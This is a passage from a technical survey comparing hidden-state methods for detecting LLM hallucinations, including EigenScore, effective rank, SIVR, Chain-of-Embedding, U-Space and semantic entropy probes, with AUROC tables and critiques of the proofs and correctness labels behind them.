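An earlier method compares the same kind of vectors with a different formula. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, also take the last token's hidden state from a middle layer of each of $K$ responses. They compute a $K \times K$ matrix $\Sigma$, which holds a covariance for each pair of responses, and average the logarithms of its eigenvalues:

$$\text{EigenScore} = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

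The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues after adding a small constant, $\alpha = 0.001$. Without this constant, two identical responses would make the determinant zero and its logarithm infinite. The table compares the two scores for two unit vectors. It uses base-10 logarithms, and it replaces covariances with plain inner products.

| Cosine between the vectors | Effective rank | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|
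| 1 | 1 | −1.35 |
| 0.99 | 1.28 | −0.83 |
| 0.6 | 1.89 | −0.10 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.00 |

Both scores rise quickly as soon as the vectors stop being identical. EigenScore also depends on the vectors' overall scale, so doubling every hidden state raises it but leaves effective rank unchanged.

The constant $\alpha$ strongly affects EigenScore when answers repeat. When asked which team had won the most Stanley Cups, LLaMA-7B answered "the detroit red wings" in every sample, though the correct answer was the Montreal Canadiens. One eigenvalue was 5.24 and the other nine were 0.001, so the score, which is the average logarithm, was −2.63. When asked where the body best absorbs iron, the model gave varied answers, including the liver, the small intestine and fat. Only three eigenvalues were 0.001, and the score was higher, at −1.40. Chen and colleagues set their cutoff at −1.74, so the method flagged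 the iron answer but missed the wrong answer about hockey.

Chen and colleagues justify the formula by noting that, for a Gaussian distribution, the logarithm of the covariance determinant equals twice the entropy, up to a constant. The connection to EigenScore is loose. Ten responses can't vary in all 4,096 dimensions of a hidden state, so the determinant of their actual covariance is zero, and the score depends on $\alpha$. The formula also subtracts the average of each vector's coordinates from that vector, whereas an ordinary covariance subtracts the average response. Whatever all the responses have in common therefore stays in $\Sigma$, so ten identical answers still produce one eigenvalue of 5.24.

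In the original experiments, which used ten samples at temperature 0.5, EigenScore on LLaMA-7B had an AUROC of 0.808 on CoQA, compared with 0.778 for the average word overlap between samples. On TriviaQA, where answers are very short, word overlap was slightly better, with 0.840 compared with EigenScore's 0.829. Chen and colleagues also clipped the most extreme 0.2 percent of activations at each end to make the model less likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC by 0.006 to 0.012.

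They found that middle layers worked better than early or final ones, and that the last token worked better than an average over tokens. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that includes EigenScore as a baseline, averages over tokens and uses the last layer by default. Results reported as EigenScore can therefore come from noticeably different scores.

### A lead of two or three thousandths

Wang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama-2-13b-chat and Mistral-7B-v0.1 on TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches. They sampled ten answers per question at temperature 1 and counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was at least 0.5. The table gives each method's AUROC, averaged over the four datasets. P(False) is the probability the model assigns to its own answer being false.

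| Score | Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-13b | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.764 | 0.755 | 0.777 |
| EigenScore | 0.762 | 0.752 | 0.771 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.759 | 0.750 | 0.774 |
| Semantic entropy, counting version | 0.759 | 0.747 | 0.775 |
| P(False) | 0.678 | 0.729 | 0.707 |
| Sampled entropy, length-adjusted | 0.616 | 0.657 | 0.637 |

Effective rank has the highest average on each model and the highest AUROC in eight of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. But its average is only 0.002 to 0.003 above the next best, and changing the number of samples changes the results much more. On TriviaQA with Llama-2-13b, its AUROC was 0.741 with ten samples, 0.776 with fifteen and 0.744 with twenty. Twenty samples contain more information than fifteen, so chance probably explains much of the rise and fall.

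A clearer advantage of effective rank is that it needs no entailment model. It took 9.5 seconds per question, about as long as generating the answers, while semantic entropy took 11.7 seconds.

The correctness labels create a larger problem. ROUGE-L is usually the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which penalizes extra words. If the reference answer is one word and the model's answer has $n$ words including that one, the score is $2/(n+1)$. "The goddess vesta" gets exactly 0.5 against the reference "Vesta", and with one more word it would get 0.4 and count as a hallucination. So longer answers are more likely to count as wrong. They also give the model more chances to vary its wording, which raises effective rank and EigenScore. An uncertainty score can therefore reach a high AUROC partly by detecting long answers.

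*The Illusion of Progress* shows that the method used to label answers as correct can change which uncertainty measure scores best. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without example answers in the prompt, ROUGE labels gave an average AUROC of 0.765 for a version of effective rank, 0.763 for EigenScore and 0.751 for semantic entropy, the same order that Wang and colleagues found on Llama-2-7b. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the order reversed, and effective rank fell to 0.638, well below the 0.760 for semantic entropy.

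On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the length of a single answer reached 0.908 under ROUGE labels, higher than any of the uncertainty scores, but only 0.644 under the judge. EigenScore correlated with answer length at 0.83 on the Llama model and 0.89 on Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy.

This is not a direct replication, because the version of effective rank in that study uses the final layer and squared singular values, and builds on a score for single responses. The answers also differed. Wang and colleagues print examples in which most answers are only a few words long, and they defend ROUGE-L as a form of keyword marking that suits such answers. That defense is reasonable for an answer like "yuri gagarin", but a lead of 0.002 is too small to trust when a change of labels can move the scores by 0.1.

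### Adding more layers

The effective rank results in the first AUROC table all use one hidden state per response ($m_2 = 1$), taken from the middle layer, so the matrix contains nothing about how a response's hidden state changes from layer to layer. The main experiments therefore test only variation across responses, although the paper also argues for measuring uncertainty within each response.

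Further experiments did add layers. The averages below are for ten samples.

| Layers per response | Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-13b | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 0.764 | 0.755 | 0.777 |
| Middle five layers | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.777 |
| Last layer | 0.763 | 0.754 | 0.771 |
| Last five layers | 0.759 | 0.760 | 0.770 |

These experiments give no consistent sign that going from one middle layer to five helps. The change lowered the average by 0.004 on Llama-2-7b, raised it by 0.004 on Llama-2-13b and left it almost unchanged on Mistral. With fifteen samples, it lowered the average by about 0.004 on Llama-2-13b, raised it by 0.003 on Mistral and made almost no difference on Llama-2-7b. With twenty samples, it raised the average by 0.003 on Llama-2-13b and by 0.001 on Mistral, and again made almost no difference on Llama-2-7b.

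The way the method combines layers may partly explain this. If all ten responses are identical and the method uses five layers, the matrix has 50 columns, but they are ten copies of the same five vectors, so its effective rank is that of the five layers in one response. If this number is similar for most responses, adding layers raises every question's score by about the same amount and barely changes the ranking. A method that measured the spread within each response separately, then combined it with the spread across responses, could still do better.

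### The single-response version and its AUROC of 0.57

Wang and colleagues tried to detect errors using only the hidden states across layers within one response. On Llama-2-7b-chat, they computed the effective rank of the hidden states from every three consecutive layers and averaged the results over the whole model. The average was around 1.9 for nearly every response. Its AUROC for detecting hallucinations was about 0.57, only slightly better than guessing.

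An effective rank of 1.9 out of a possible 3 can reflect little change between layers. Three vectors of equal length have this effective rank when the cosine between each pair is about 0.95. High similarity is expected from the model's structure, since each layer adds an update to the previous hidden state. The average over all layers may therefore mostly reflect this structure, which is the same for right and wrong answers.

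Other fixed formulas for single responses have had mixed results. *The Illusion of Progress* tested LogDet, which applies a log-determinant to the hidden states of one response. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, LogDet's average AUROC was 0.520 on Llama and 0.544 on Mistral without example answers, and about 0.64 on both with five examples.

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, looked more closely at when such formulas fail. They wrote responses of the form "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", made some of them wrong by changing the number, and ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over the finished text. They computed several statistics from the hidden states, including matrix entropy, which is the logarithm of an effective rank computed from squared singular values across the tokens of a single layer.

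For the largest errors, matrix entropy had an AUROC of 0.92 on multiplication, 0.56 on dates in history and 0.53 on counting words. When the researchers mixed the three subjects, its AUROC was 0.56, even at the best of the model's 32 layers. The AUROC of a related statistic, the log-determinant of the inner products between tokens, fell from 0.92 on multiplication to 0.57 on the mixture. That statistic's typical value differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers.

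Yeats and colleagues corrected for this by changing the number in each response in six ways, such as adding 1 or subtracting 5, and computing the same statistic for each altered version. They then measured how far the original response stood out from the altered ones. With this correction, matrix entropy reached 0.96 on the mixture, even for the smallest errors.

None of these responses was sampled, so sampling noise can't explain the weak uncorrected results. The hidden states contained the information, but the uncorrected statistic also depended on the subject of the question. The correction requires locating the answer in the text and running the model several more times, and the experiment used only numerical answers in a fixed template. The experiment doesn't establish why the layer-by-layer version failed on Llama-2, but it offers an alternative to Wang and colleagues' explanation.

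### The argument from sampling noise

Wang and colleagues attribute the AUROC of 0.57 to aleatoric uncertainty. In their view, the random choice of each token disturbs the hidden states, the disturbances grow as the response gets longer, and they eventually hide the effect of missing knowledge. To make this precise, they describe generation as a sequence of hidden states $h_t$, one for each step, with the model's parameters written as $\theta$:

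$$y_t \sim p(y_t \mid h_{t-1}; \theta), \qquad h_t = f(h_{t-1}, y_t; \theta)$$

The model draws a token $y_t$ and then updates its hidden state $h_t$ with a fixed function $f$. The paper applies the variance decomposition to the hidden state instead of the answer, so the aleatoric term becomes $\mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(h_t \mid \theta)]$ and the epistemic term becomes $\mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[h_t \mid \theta])$.

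Lemma 1 says that the aleatoric term is at least a certain size:

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(h_t \mid \theta)] \ge \mathbb{E}_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{h_{t-1}}\big[\|J_y\|_F^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}(y_t \mid h_{t-1}; \theta)\big] + \Delta$$

Here $J_y$ is a matrix of derivatives that measures how much the hidden state changes when the chosen token's vector changes. The squared Frobenius norm, $\|J_y\|_F^2$, is the sum of its squared entries, and $\Delta$ is a small correction. The product is large when the hidden state changes a lot with the token and the choice of token is very uncertain.

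Lemma 2 says that the epistemic term is at most a certain size:

$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[h_t \mid \theta]) \le \|G_t\|_F^2 \cdot \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_\theta) + \epsilon_t$$

The matrix $G_t$ measures how much the average hidden state changes with the parameters, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_\theta)$ is the total variance of the parameters, and $\epsilon_t$ is another correction. If training leaves little doubt about the right parameters, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_\theta)$ should be small.

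Proposition 1 combines the two lemmas. It states that the aleatoric term may be much larger than the epistemic term, assuming that the plausible parameter settings lie close together and that the model's layers amplify small differences in their input (representational expansion).

The abstract says the paper will "theoretically demonstrate the necessity" of measuring uncertainty both internally and externally. The appendix is more cautious, calling the analysis "heuristic rather than a strict universal proof" and the proposition a qualitative tendency under certain conditions. This caution is warranted because several important steps are assumptions.

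### Steps the proofs assume

The growth of noise from step to step is one of them. For fixed parameters, the variance of the hidden state has two sources:

$$\mathrm{Var}(h_t \mid \theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(h_t \mid h_{t-1}, \theta)]}_{\text{new noise from this token}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[h_t \mid h_{t-1}, \theta])}_{\text{noise inherited from earlier tokens}}$$

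The proof of Lemma 1 starts from this equation but analyzes only the new noise. Leaving out the inherited noise is valid for a lower bound, since a variance can't be negative. But the claim that noise accumulates is about the inherited noise, so the lemma can't show whether that claim is true.

For example, suppose the hidden state is a single number, with $h_t = c\,h_{t-1} + \text{noise}$, where the noise at each step is independent and has variance 1. If $c = 0.5$, the total variance levels off at 1.33. If $c = 1$, it grows by 1 at every step without limit. The lower bound in Lemma 1 is 1 in both cases, so we can't use it to tell whether noise accumulates or fades.

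The growth in Proposition 1 follows from an assumption of representational expansion. As stated, this assumption is about changes from layer to layer, where the model makes no random choices. The paper notes that residual connections and layer normalization limit the expansion.

The Frobenius norm in Lemma 1 is another problem. If $V$ is the covariance matrix of the token's vector, the token contributes a variance of approximately $\mathrm{Tr}(J_y^\top J_y V)$ to the hidden state. The proof replaces this with $\|J_y\|_F^2 \cdot \mathrm{Var}(y_t)$. In general, this replacement is valid only if the token's vector has the same variance in every direction or the hidden state responds equally strongly to every direction. In both cases, $\mathrm{Var}(y_t)$ must mean the variance per direction.

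Suppose that a token's vector has only two coordinates, and that the hidden state changes by three times any change in the first coordinate but doesn't depend on the second. Then $\|J_y\|_F^2 = 9$. If the token varies only in the second coordinate, with variance 1, the hidden state doesn't vary at all, yet the product $\|J_y\|_F^2 \, \mathrm{Var}(y_t)$ is 9. When $\mathrm{Var}(y_t)$ means total variance, this product is an upper bound on the variance passed on. Lemma 2 correctly uses the inequality as an upper bound, but Lemma 1 needs a lower bound.

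Equal variance in all directions is also unrealistic for language. When a model splits its probability between two tokens, all the variance lies along the line between their two vectors. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the 4,095 dimensions perpendicular to that line have zero variance.

In the proof of Proposition 1, Wang and colleagues also state that most tokens in a response have high entropy, but they don't measure this. Measurements elsewhere suggest the opposite. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition mathematics at temperature 1. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20 percent exceeded 0.672, which is slightly less than the entropy of an even choice between two tokens (0.693).

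Chat models may be especially predictable. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) compares base and chat versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 by their branching factor, the effective number of tokens a model chooses between at each step. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) uses the same measure and reports that training a model to follow instructions typically divides the branching factor by 2 to 5, and can reduce it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. The branching factor also tends to decline as a response continues, so later tokens usually add less new noise.

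This contradicts the claim that most tokens are highly uncertain, but it doesn't rule out large differences between responses. Short factual answers may have most of their uncertainty in one or two tokens, and an early difference can affect everything that follows.

The paper also assumes that the epistemic term in Lemma 2 is small. If each of 7 billion parameters had a variance of only one millionth, their total variance would still be 7,000. The bound would then be small only if the hidden state were extremely insensitive to the parameters. The paper argues that it is, based on the general stability of well-trained models, but doesn't measure this.

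### What several samples can reveal

Even if all these steps were correct, the proposition wouldn't explain why sampling more responses helps. Each model's parameters are fixed in the experiments, so the epistemic term is zero no matter how many responses the model gives. The spread of hidden states across responses estimates $\mathrm{Var}(h_t \mid \theta)$, which the paper calls aleatoric and treats as noise.

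The temperature experiments fit this reading. On Mistral-7B, effective rank from the middle layer had an average AUROC of 0.677 at temperature 0.1, 0.773 at 0.5, 0.777 at 1 and 0.644 at 2. Detection is much worse at 0.1 than at 0.5 or 1 because the responses hardly differ, so the method has little to measure. Lowering the temperature removes sampling noise, so detection should have improved if that noise were merely hiding the useful signal. At 2, the problem is probably too many poor answers, which Kuhn and colleagues also found at high temperatures.

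Variation across responses can predict errors without Proposition 1, because a model that lacks knowledge often spreads its probability over several answers, as in the "kichwa" example. Wang and colleagues say something similar when they describe samples as a way to explore a model's different paths.

The proposition also doesn't cover differences between the layers of one response. Both terms in the decomposition describe how a hidden state varies over possible responses or possible parameters. The score with an AUROC of 0.57 measured how hidden states differ between neighboring layers in a response the model had already written, and that quantity appears in neither lemma.

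A large amount of noise also doesn't necessarily hide a signal. Suppose that one of the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state is close to 0 when the model knows the answer and close to 1 when it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each value, and that the other numbers vary for unrelated reasons, with a total variance of 1,000. The signal accounts for less than 0.1 percent of the total variance, but anyone who knew which number to read could separate the two cases almost perfectly. A trained classifier might be able to single out that number, which an average effective rank can't do. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, by Srey, Wu and colleagues, trains a classifier on how the hidden states of a single response spread at each token and layer.

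## Internal variance: a signal learned from the layers and tokens of one response

Srey and colleagues presented their classifier, Sequential Internal Variance Representation (SIVR), at the ACL conference in July 2026. They assume only that a model's uncertainty about a token affects how its hidden states spread across the layers. For each token, SIVR computes two numbers that describe this spread and one that describes the next-token probabilities. A small transformer then learns which sequences of these numbers accompany errors by training on answers labeled right or wrong.

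### Three numbers for each token

A model with $L$ layers has $L+1$ vectors for each token $t$, counting the one that enters the first layer. The generalized variance measures the volume that these vectors span. If $\Sigma_t$ is their covariance matrix and $\alpha$ is a small constant, it equals

$$v_t = \log\det(\Sigma_t + \alpha I) = \sum_i \log \lambda_i$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues after adding $\alpha$. EigenScore applies a similar formula to the hidden states of several responses, while SIVR applies it to the layers of a single token.

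Because the formula adds logarithms, one direction with little variation can lower the result sharply. Eigenvalues of 4 and 4 give 2.77, but 7.99 and 0.01 give −2.53, although the total variance is 8 in both cases. SIVR therefore adds the circular variance, which depends only on where the vectors point. It rescales every vector to length 1 and averages them. If $\bar{u}_t$ is that average, the circular variance is

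$$c_t = 1 - \|\bar{u}_t\|$$

Suppose a token has only three vectors, which after rescaling are $(1, 0)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their average is about $(0.53, 0.60)$, which has length 0.80, so the circular variance is 0.20. The variance would be 0 if all three pointed the same way and 1 if they canceled out.

The third number is the entropy of the next-token distribution. It comes from the model's output probabilities, so SIVR doesn't rely on hidden states alone.

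The transformer receives these three numbers for every token, along with the hidden states' coordinates on the ten directions in which they vary most (their principal components). It processes the whole sequence in order and outputs a probability that the response is wrong. Srey and colleagues illustrate why the sequence matters with the false statement that Praia, the capital of Cape Verde, is a city in Portugal. The generalized variance starts high and settles, then jumps at the word "Portugal".

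### Results against probes and sampling methods

The main experiments used three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and twelve datasets. Seven datasets contain questions on subjects such as trivia, medicine and mathematics, and five contain statements for the model to judge true or false. Each dataset had roughly 600 to 1,500 items. The trained methods used 80 percent of the items for training and 20 percent for testing.

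Of the four other trained methods in the comparison, SAPLMA and TAD had the highest average AUROC. SAPLMA reads only the last token's hidden state, and TAD uses attention weights and token probabilities. SAR samples several responses, as semantic entropy does, but gives less weight to tokens that add little to the meaning. The table shows AUROC averaged over all twelve datasets.

| Method | Responses used | Needs correctness labels | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
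|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIVR | One | Yes | 0.795 | 0.809 | 0.781 |
| TAD | One | Yes | 0.783 | 0.758 | 0.752 |
| SAPLMA | One | Yes | 0.747 | 0.767 | 0.733 |
| Semantic entropy | Several | No | 0.689 | 0.692 | 0.678 |
| SAR | Several | No | 0.656 | 0.658 | 0.690 |
| Token entropy | One | No | 0.676 | 0.670 | 0.660 |

Averaged over the twelve datasets, SIVR leads semantic entropy by more than 0.10 on every model, but this probably overstates its advantage on short factual answers. Ten of the datasets use prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, and semantic entropy was designed for short answers. On TriviaQA and SciQ, where the prompt asks only for the final answer, SIVR leads the better of the two sampling methods by 0.017 to 0.088.

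The test sets are also small. TriviaQA had 200 test questions, and with 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a lead of one or two points on a single dataset could easily be chance. The averages are steadier. SIVR is much faster than sampling. On TriviaQA with the smallest model, it took 0.26 seconds per question, compared with 5.20 for semantic entropy.

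Srey and colleagues then removed parts of the input and retrained the classifier.

| Input to the transformer | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.795 | 0.809 | 0.781 |
| Hidden states only | 0.781 | 0.788 | 0.755 |
| Two variances and token entropy | 0.777 | 0.753 | 0.763 |
| Two variances only | 0.771 | 0.740 | 0.713 |

Using three numbers per token works almost as well as using thousands on two of the models, and better on Ministral. But the variances are only part of the reason for SIVR's success. A transformer that reads the hidden states of every token already beats SAPLMA by 0.02 to 0.03 AUROC. Replacing the transformer with a recurrent network, an older design that processes tokens one at a time, lowered AUROC by 0.043 to 0.071, more than removing the variances and token entropy did on any model.

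### Chain-of-Embedding and the limits of a fixed formula

Chain-of-Embedding also measures how hidden states change across layers, but it needs no labels. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation*, average a response's hidden states over its tokens at each layer. This gives a path $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_L$ through the model. For each step they measure the distance $M$ between neighboring points and the angle $A$ between the two vectors, then divide both by the corresponding values for the whole path:

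$$\text{CoE-R} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(\frac{M(h_l, h_{l+1})}{M(h_0, h_L)} - \frac{A(h_l, h_{l+1})}{A(h_0, h_L)}\right)$$

In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, correct responses had longer steps and smaller angles than incorrect ones, so a higher score is meant to indicate a more reliable response.

A second version, CoE-C, represents each step as an arrow in a plane, with length $M$ and angle $A$, and takes the length of the average arrow. Differences between the angles make the average arrow shorter. For example, two arrows of length 1 at 0 and 90 degrees have an average of length 0.71, while two arrows of length 1 both at 45 degrees have an average of length 1. Large angles alone do not lower CoE-C, because adding the same amount to every angle leaves it unchanged.

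On mathematics problems, CoE-R averaged an AUROC of 0.694 across seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, compared with 0.661 for entropy, the best competing method. But the results varied widely. On Qwen1.5-7B, CoE-R scored 0.384 and CoE-C scored 0.772.

Both versions did much worse when Srey and colleagues retested them. CoE-C's average AUROC ranged from 0.523 to 0.613 across the three main models, and CoE-R's from 0.457 to 0.542. On SciQ, CoE-R scored 0.654 with Llama-3.2-3B but 0.323 with Llama-3.1-8B. A score of 0.323 still indicates a relationship with correctness, because reversing the ranking would give 0.677. The formula uses a fixed direction for this relationship, which was wrong for the larger model. A classifier trained with labels can learn the direction, and AUROC was consistently higher when Srey and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the distance and angle features.

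Averaging also hides errors that affect only one token. Suppose the generalized variance is 10 for nine tokens of an answer and 15 for the tenth, which names the wrong city. The average is 10.5. If correct answers average anywhere from 9 to 11 depending on the subject, that average doesn't reveal the error, but a classifier that uses each token's value can detect the jump. Training and testing on one dataset also helps because it keeps the subject roughly constant. Yeats and colleagues found that a hidden-state statistic could vary more between subjects than between right and wrong answers.

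These differences could explain why SIVR works even though the average effective rank across layers scored only 0.57. No experiment has tested this directly, and the effective-rank result came from an older model and a different statistic. SIVR can also miss errors that affect a single token. When asked which Gilbert and Sullivan operetta is subtitled "The Witch's Curse", one model answered *The Mikado* instead of *Ruddigore*, and SIVR gave the answer only a 0.25 probability of being wrong.

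A fixed formula can do better if it uses more of each token's path through the layers. In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, Bu, Zou and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between a token's hidden state at each layer and its hidden state at the final layer. They then find the layer where the similarity curve bends most sharply. Their score indicates confidence in a token if the similarity varies little before that layer and rises steeply afterward. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score's AUROC was 0.028 to 0.065 higher than that of semantic entropy on four question-answering datasets, though it was only 0.006 higher than that of SAR on CoQA.

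### What the labels cost

SIVR must be trained on answers labeled as correct or incorrect, with a new set for each model because hidden states differ between models. The experiments used roughly 500 to 1,200 labeled answers per dataset, although Srey and colleagues report satisfactory results with 128. A probe can also be trained to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness, in which case training requires repeated sampling instead of reference answers.

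SIVR's classifier is trained on labels that record only whether an answer was wrong, so it isn't trained to distinguish missing knowledge from an ambiguous question. It may also learn flaws in the labeling. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B, its AUROC was 0.994 for long responses, 0.832 for medium ones and 0.847 for short ones. Srey and colleagues suggest that longer sequences show clearer patterns of error. Another possible reason is that the labels came from ROUGE-L, which can penalize extra words. Long answers may therefore have been marked wrong because of their length, which a transformer that reads the whole response can learn to detect. Length can't explain the whole result, since SIVR also worked well on short responses.

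Performance drops most when the training questions come from a different dataset than the test questions. Srey and colleagues tested this with Ministral-8B, training on one of the seven question datasets and testing on another.

| Input | AUROC, same dataset | AUROC, different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Two variances and token entropy | 0.727 | 0.606 |
| Full SIVR | 0.733 | 0.587 |
| Hidden states only | 0.712 | 0.494 |

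The variances and token entropy transfer better than the hidden states, which do no better than chance on new datasets. But on the same seven datasets, semantic entropy averaged 0.663 and token entropy 0.644, and neither needs training. SIVR therefore did worse on an unfamiliar dataset than token entropy, which is one of its inputs.

### U-Space: directions taken from words

*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) uses the meanings of words in place of labels. It starts from the J-lens, an existing technique that estimates how a change in a middle layer's hidden state affects the final layer, averaged over ordinary text. The J-lens gives each word in the vocabulary a direction in the middle layer. Moving a hidden state along the direction for "unclear" should make the model more likely to write "unclear".

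Braun and colleagues took 61 words expressing doubt and 348 expressing certainty from published lists and sorted both sets into four categories: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each category, they subtracted the average direction of the certainty words from that of the doubt words. They then made the four resulting directions perpendicular to one another, and these directions span the U-Space.

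To score a response, the method takes the hidden state at the end of the model's written reasoning, from a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. It measures how strongly this state points along each of the four directions and rescales the four numbers so that, as a vector, they have length 2. If the rescaled numbers are $a_1, \dots, a_4$, the alignment is

$$A = \sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{4} \big[\ln(1 + e^{a_c})\big]^2}$$

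Each term is positive, so pointing away from one category can't cancel pointing toward another. The alignment is 2.63 for a state that points equally toward all four categories and 0.63 for one that points equally away from them. The final uncertainty score is $A$ multiplied by the average token entropy of the reasoning.

The experiments used Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small, which write out their reasoning before answering. U-Space had an average AUROC of 0.711 across the three models and four benchmarks, compared with 0.678 for semantic entropy from ten samples. Wrong responses tended to be longer, and length alone reached 0.686. To control for length, Braun and colleagues divided the responses into ten groups of similar length and computed AUROC within each group. AUROC fell to 0.524 for length, 0.660 for semantic entropy and 0.692 for U-Space. Within these groups, alignment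 alone scored 0.669 and token entropy alone 0.659, so combining the two factors improved the score.

The alignment reflects more than how often the model writes words of doubt. Counting those words in the reasoning gave a length-controlled AUROC of only 0.521 to 0.586. U-Space still reached 0.686 on the 77 percent of Gemma's responses whose reasoning contained none of them.

Applying the four directions to each token can also show when uncertainty arises and what kind it is. Asked whether Hamlet was left-handed and whether he loved Ophelia, Qwen3.5 replied that Shakespeare never specifies which hand Hamlet uses. At "specifies", the reading mostly indicated missing information. It shifted to conflicting evidence as the answer contrasted Hamlet's love with his cruelty.

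To check whether the model distinguishes these categories, Braun and colleagues wrote twelve pairs of prompts for each one. In one pair, a shipment's handling fee was either 85 pounds or "never recorded". The average difference between the hidden states for the missing-information pairs corresponded to words such as "inability" and "impossible", while the difference for pairs with conflicting sources corresponded to "controversial" and "contentious". However, the categories overlap considerably, as the average differences for ambiguity, missing information and conflicting evidence had cosine similarities of 0.51 to 0.65 with one another. The token-level readings are individual examples, so they don't establish how often the method identifies the right cause.

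Adding one of the U-Space directions to Qwen3.5's hidden states could make the model hesitate even on simple questions. This is evidence that the directions influence what the model writes and don't just correlate with it.

### Do these signals transfer between datasets?

Hidden-state signals may work only on the kind of question used to find them. The best evidence for this objection is in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, where Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained a linear probe on each of 16 datasets to predict from a hidden state whether the model would answer correctly. Each probe's weights define an uncertainty direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, directions from different datasets were nearly perpendicular, and most probes performed close to chance on the other datasets. Cohen and colleagues conclude that models represent several distinct kinds of uncertainty.

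The small cosines are weak evidence for this conclusion. Suppose every probe is the sum of the same vector, of length 1, and a random error of length 3. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the errors are almost perpendicular to each other and to the shared vector, so the cosine between two probes is about $1/(1+9) = 0.1$, even though the probes share a direction.

The poor accuracy on other datasets is stronger evidence, but some of these probes had learned little that could transfer. Even at the best layer, their accuracy on their own datasets with Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.577 to 0.763. However, probes often transferred well among mathematics datasets and among fact-lookup datasets, and transfer improved in models trained to follow instructions.

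Braun and colleagues found that transfer depends on how a probe is fitted. They trained several probes on 256 labeled responses from one benchmark, used 256 more to choose settings, and tested the probes on the other three benchmarks. One probe was a logistic regression, as in Cohen and colleagues' work. Another, the mean-difference probe, used the difference between the average hidden states of wrong and right responses. The table gives AUROC without length control.

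| Score | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, same benchmark | 0.810 | 0.792 | 0.754 |
| Logistic regression, other benchmarks | 0.649 | 0.659 | 0.616 |
| Mean difference, same benchmark | 0.773 | 0.722 | 0.700 |
| Mean difference, other benchmarks | 0.731 | 0.687 | 0.686 |
| U-Space, no labels | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.657 |
| Semantic entropy, no labels | 0.683 | 0.694 | 0.658 |

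Logistic regression lost 0.13 to 0.16 on other benchmarks, while the mean-difference probe lost at most about 0.04. With only 256 examples and thousands of dimensions, logistic regression can fit features that happen to separate right from wrong answers on one benchmark. The mean-difference probe is less prone to this. Its smaller drop suggests that part of the uncertainty signal is common to all four benchmarks, even if the best direction differs for each.

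Labels are most useful when future questions resemble the labeled ones. Logistic regression beat U-Space by 0.05 to 0.10 on the benchmark it was trained on, but trailed U-Space by 0.04 to 0.08 on the others.

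## Semantic entropy probes: predicting the spread of samples from one hidden state

The hidden states of a prompt determine the distribution of answers a model will give, so if sampled answers would disagree, the hidden states should contain some sign of this before sampling. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) looked for that sign with a linear probe in *Semantic Entropy Probes*. Unlike most probes, which learn to predict whether an answer is right, this one learns to predict whether the question has high semantic entropy, so its training needs no reference answers.

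### Training the probe

Kossen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each training question at temperature 1 and computed the counting version of semantic entropy. They then split the scores into high and low at the cutoff $\gamma$ that keeps each group closest to its own average:

$$\gamma^* = \arg\min_{\gamma}\Big[\sum_{H_j < \gamma}(H_j - \bar{H}_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{H_j \ge \gamma}(H_j - \bar{H}_{\text{high}})^2\Big]$$

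For scores of 0, 0, 0.3, 1.6 and 2.0, the best cutoff lies between 0.3 and 1.6. The squared distances from each group's mean then add up to 0.14, compared with about 1.6 or more for any other split.

The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state $h$ of a greedy response:

$$P(\text{high entropy}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(w \cdot h + b))}$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The hidden state comes either from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, or from the last token of the answer. For the main comparisons, Kossen and colleagues joined the hidden states of five neighboring layers into one vector.

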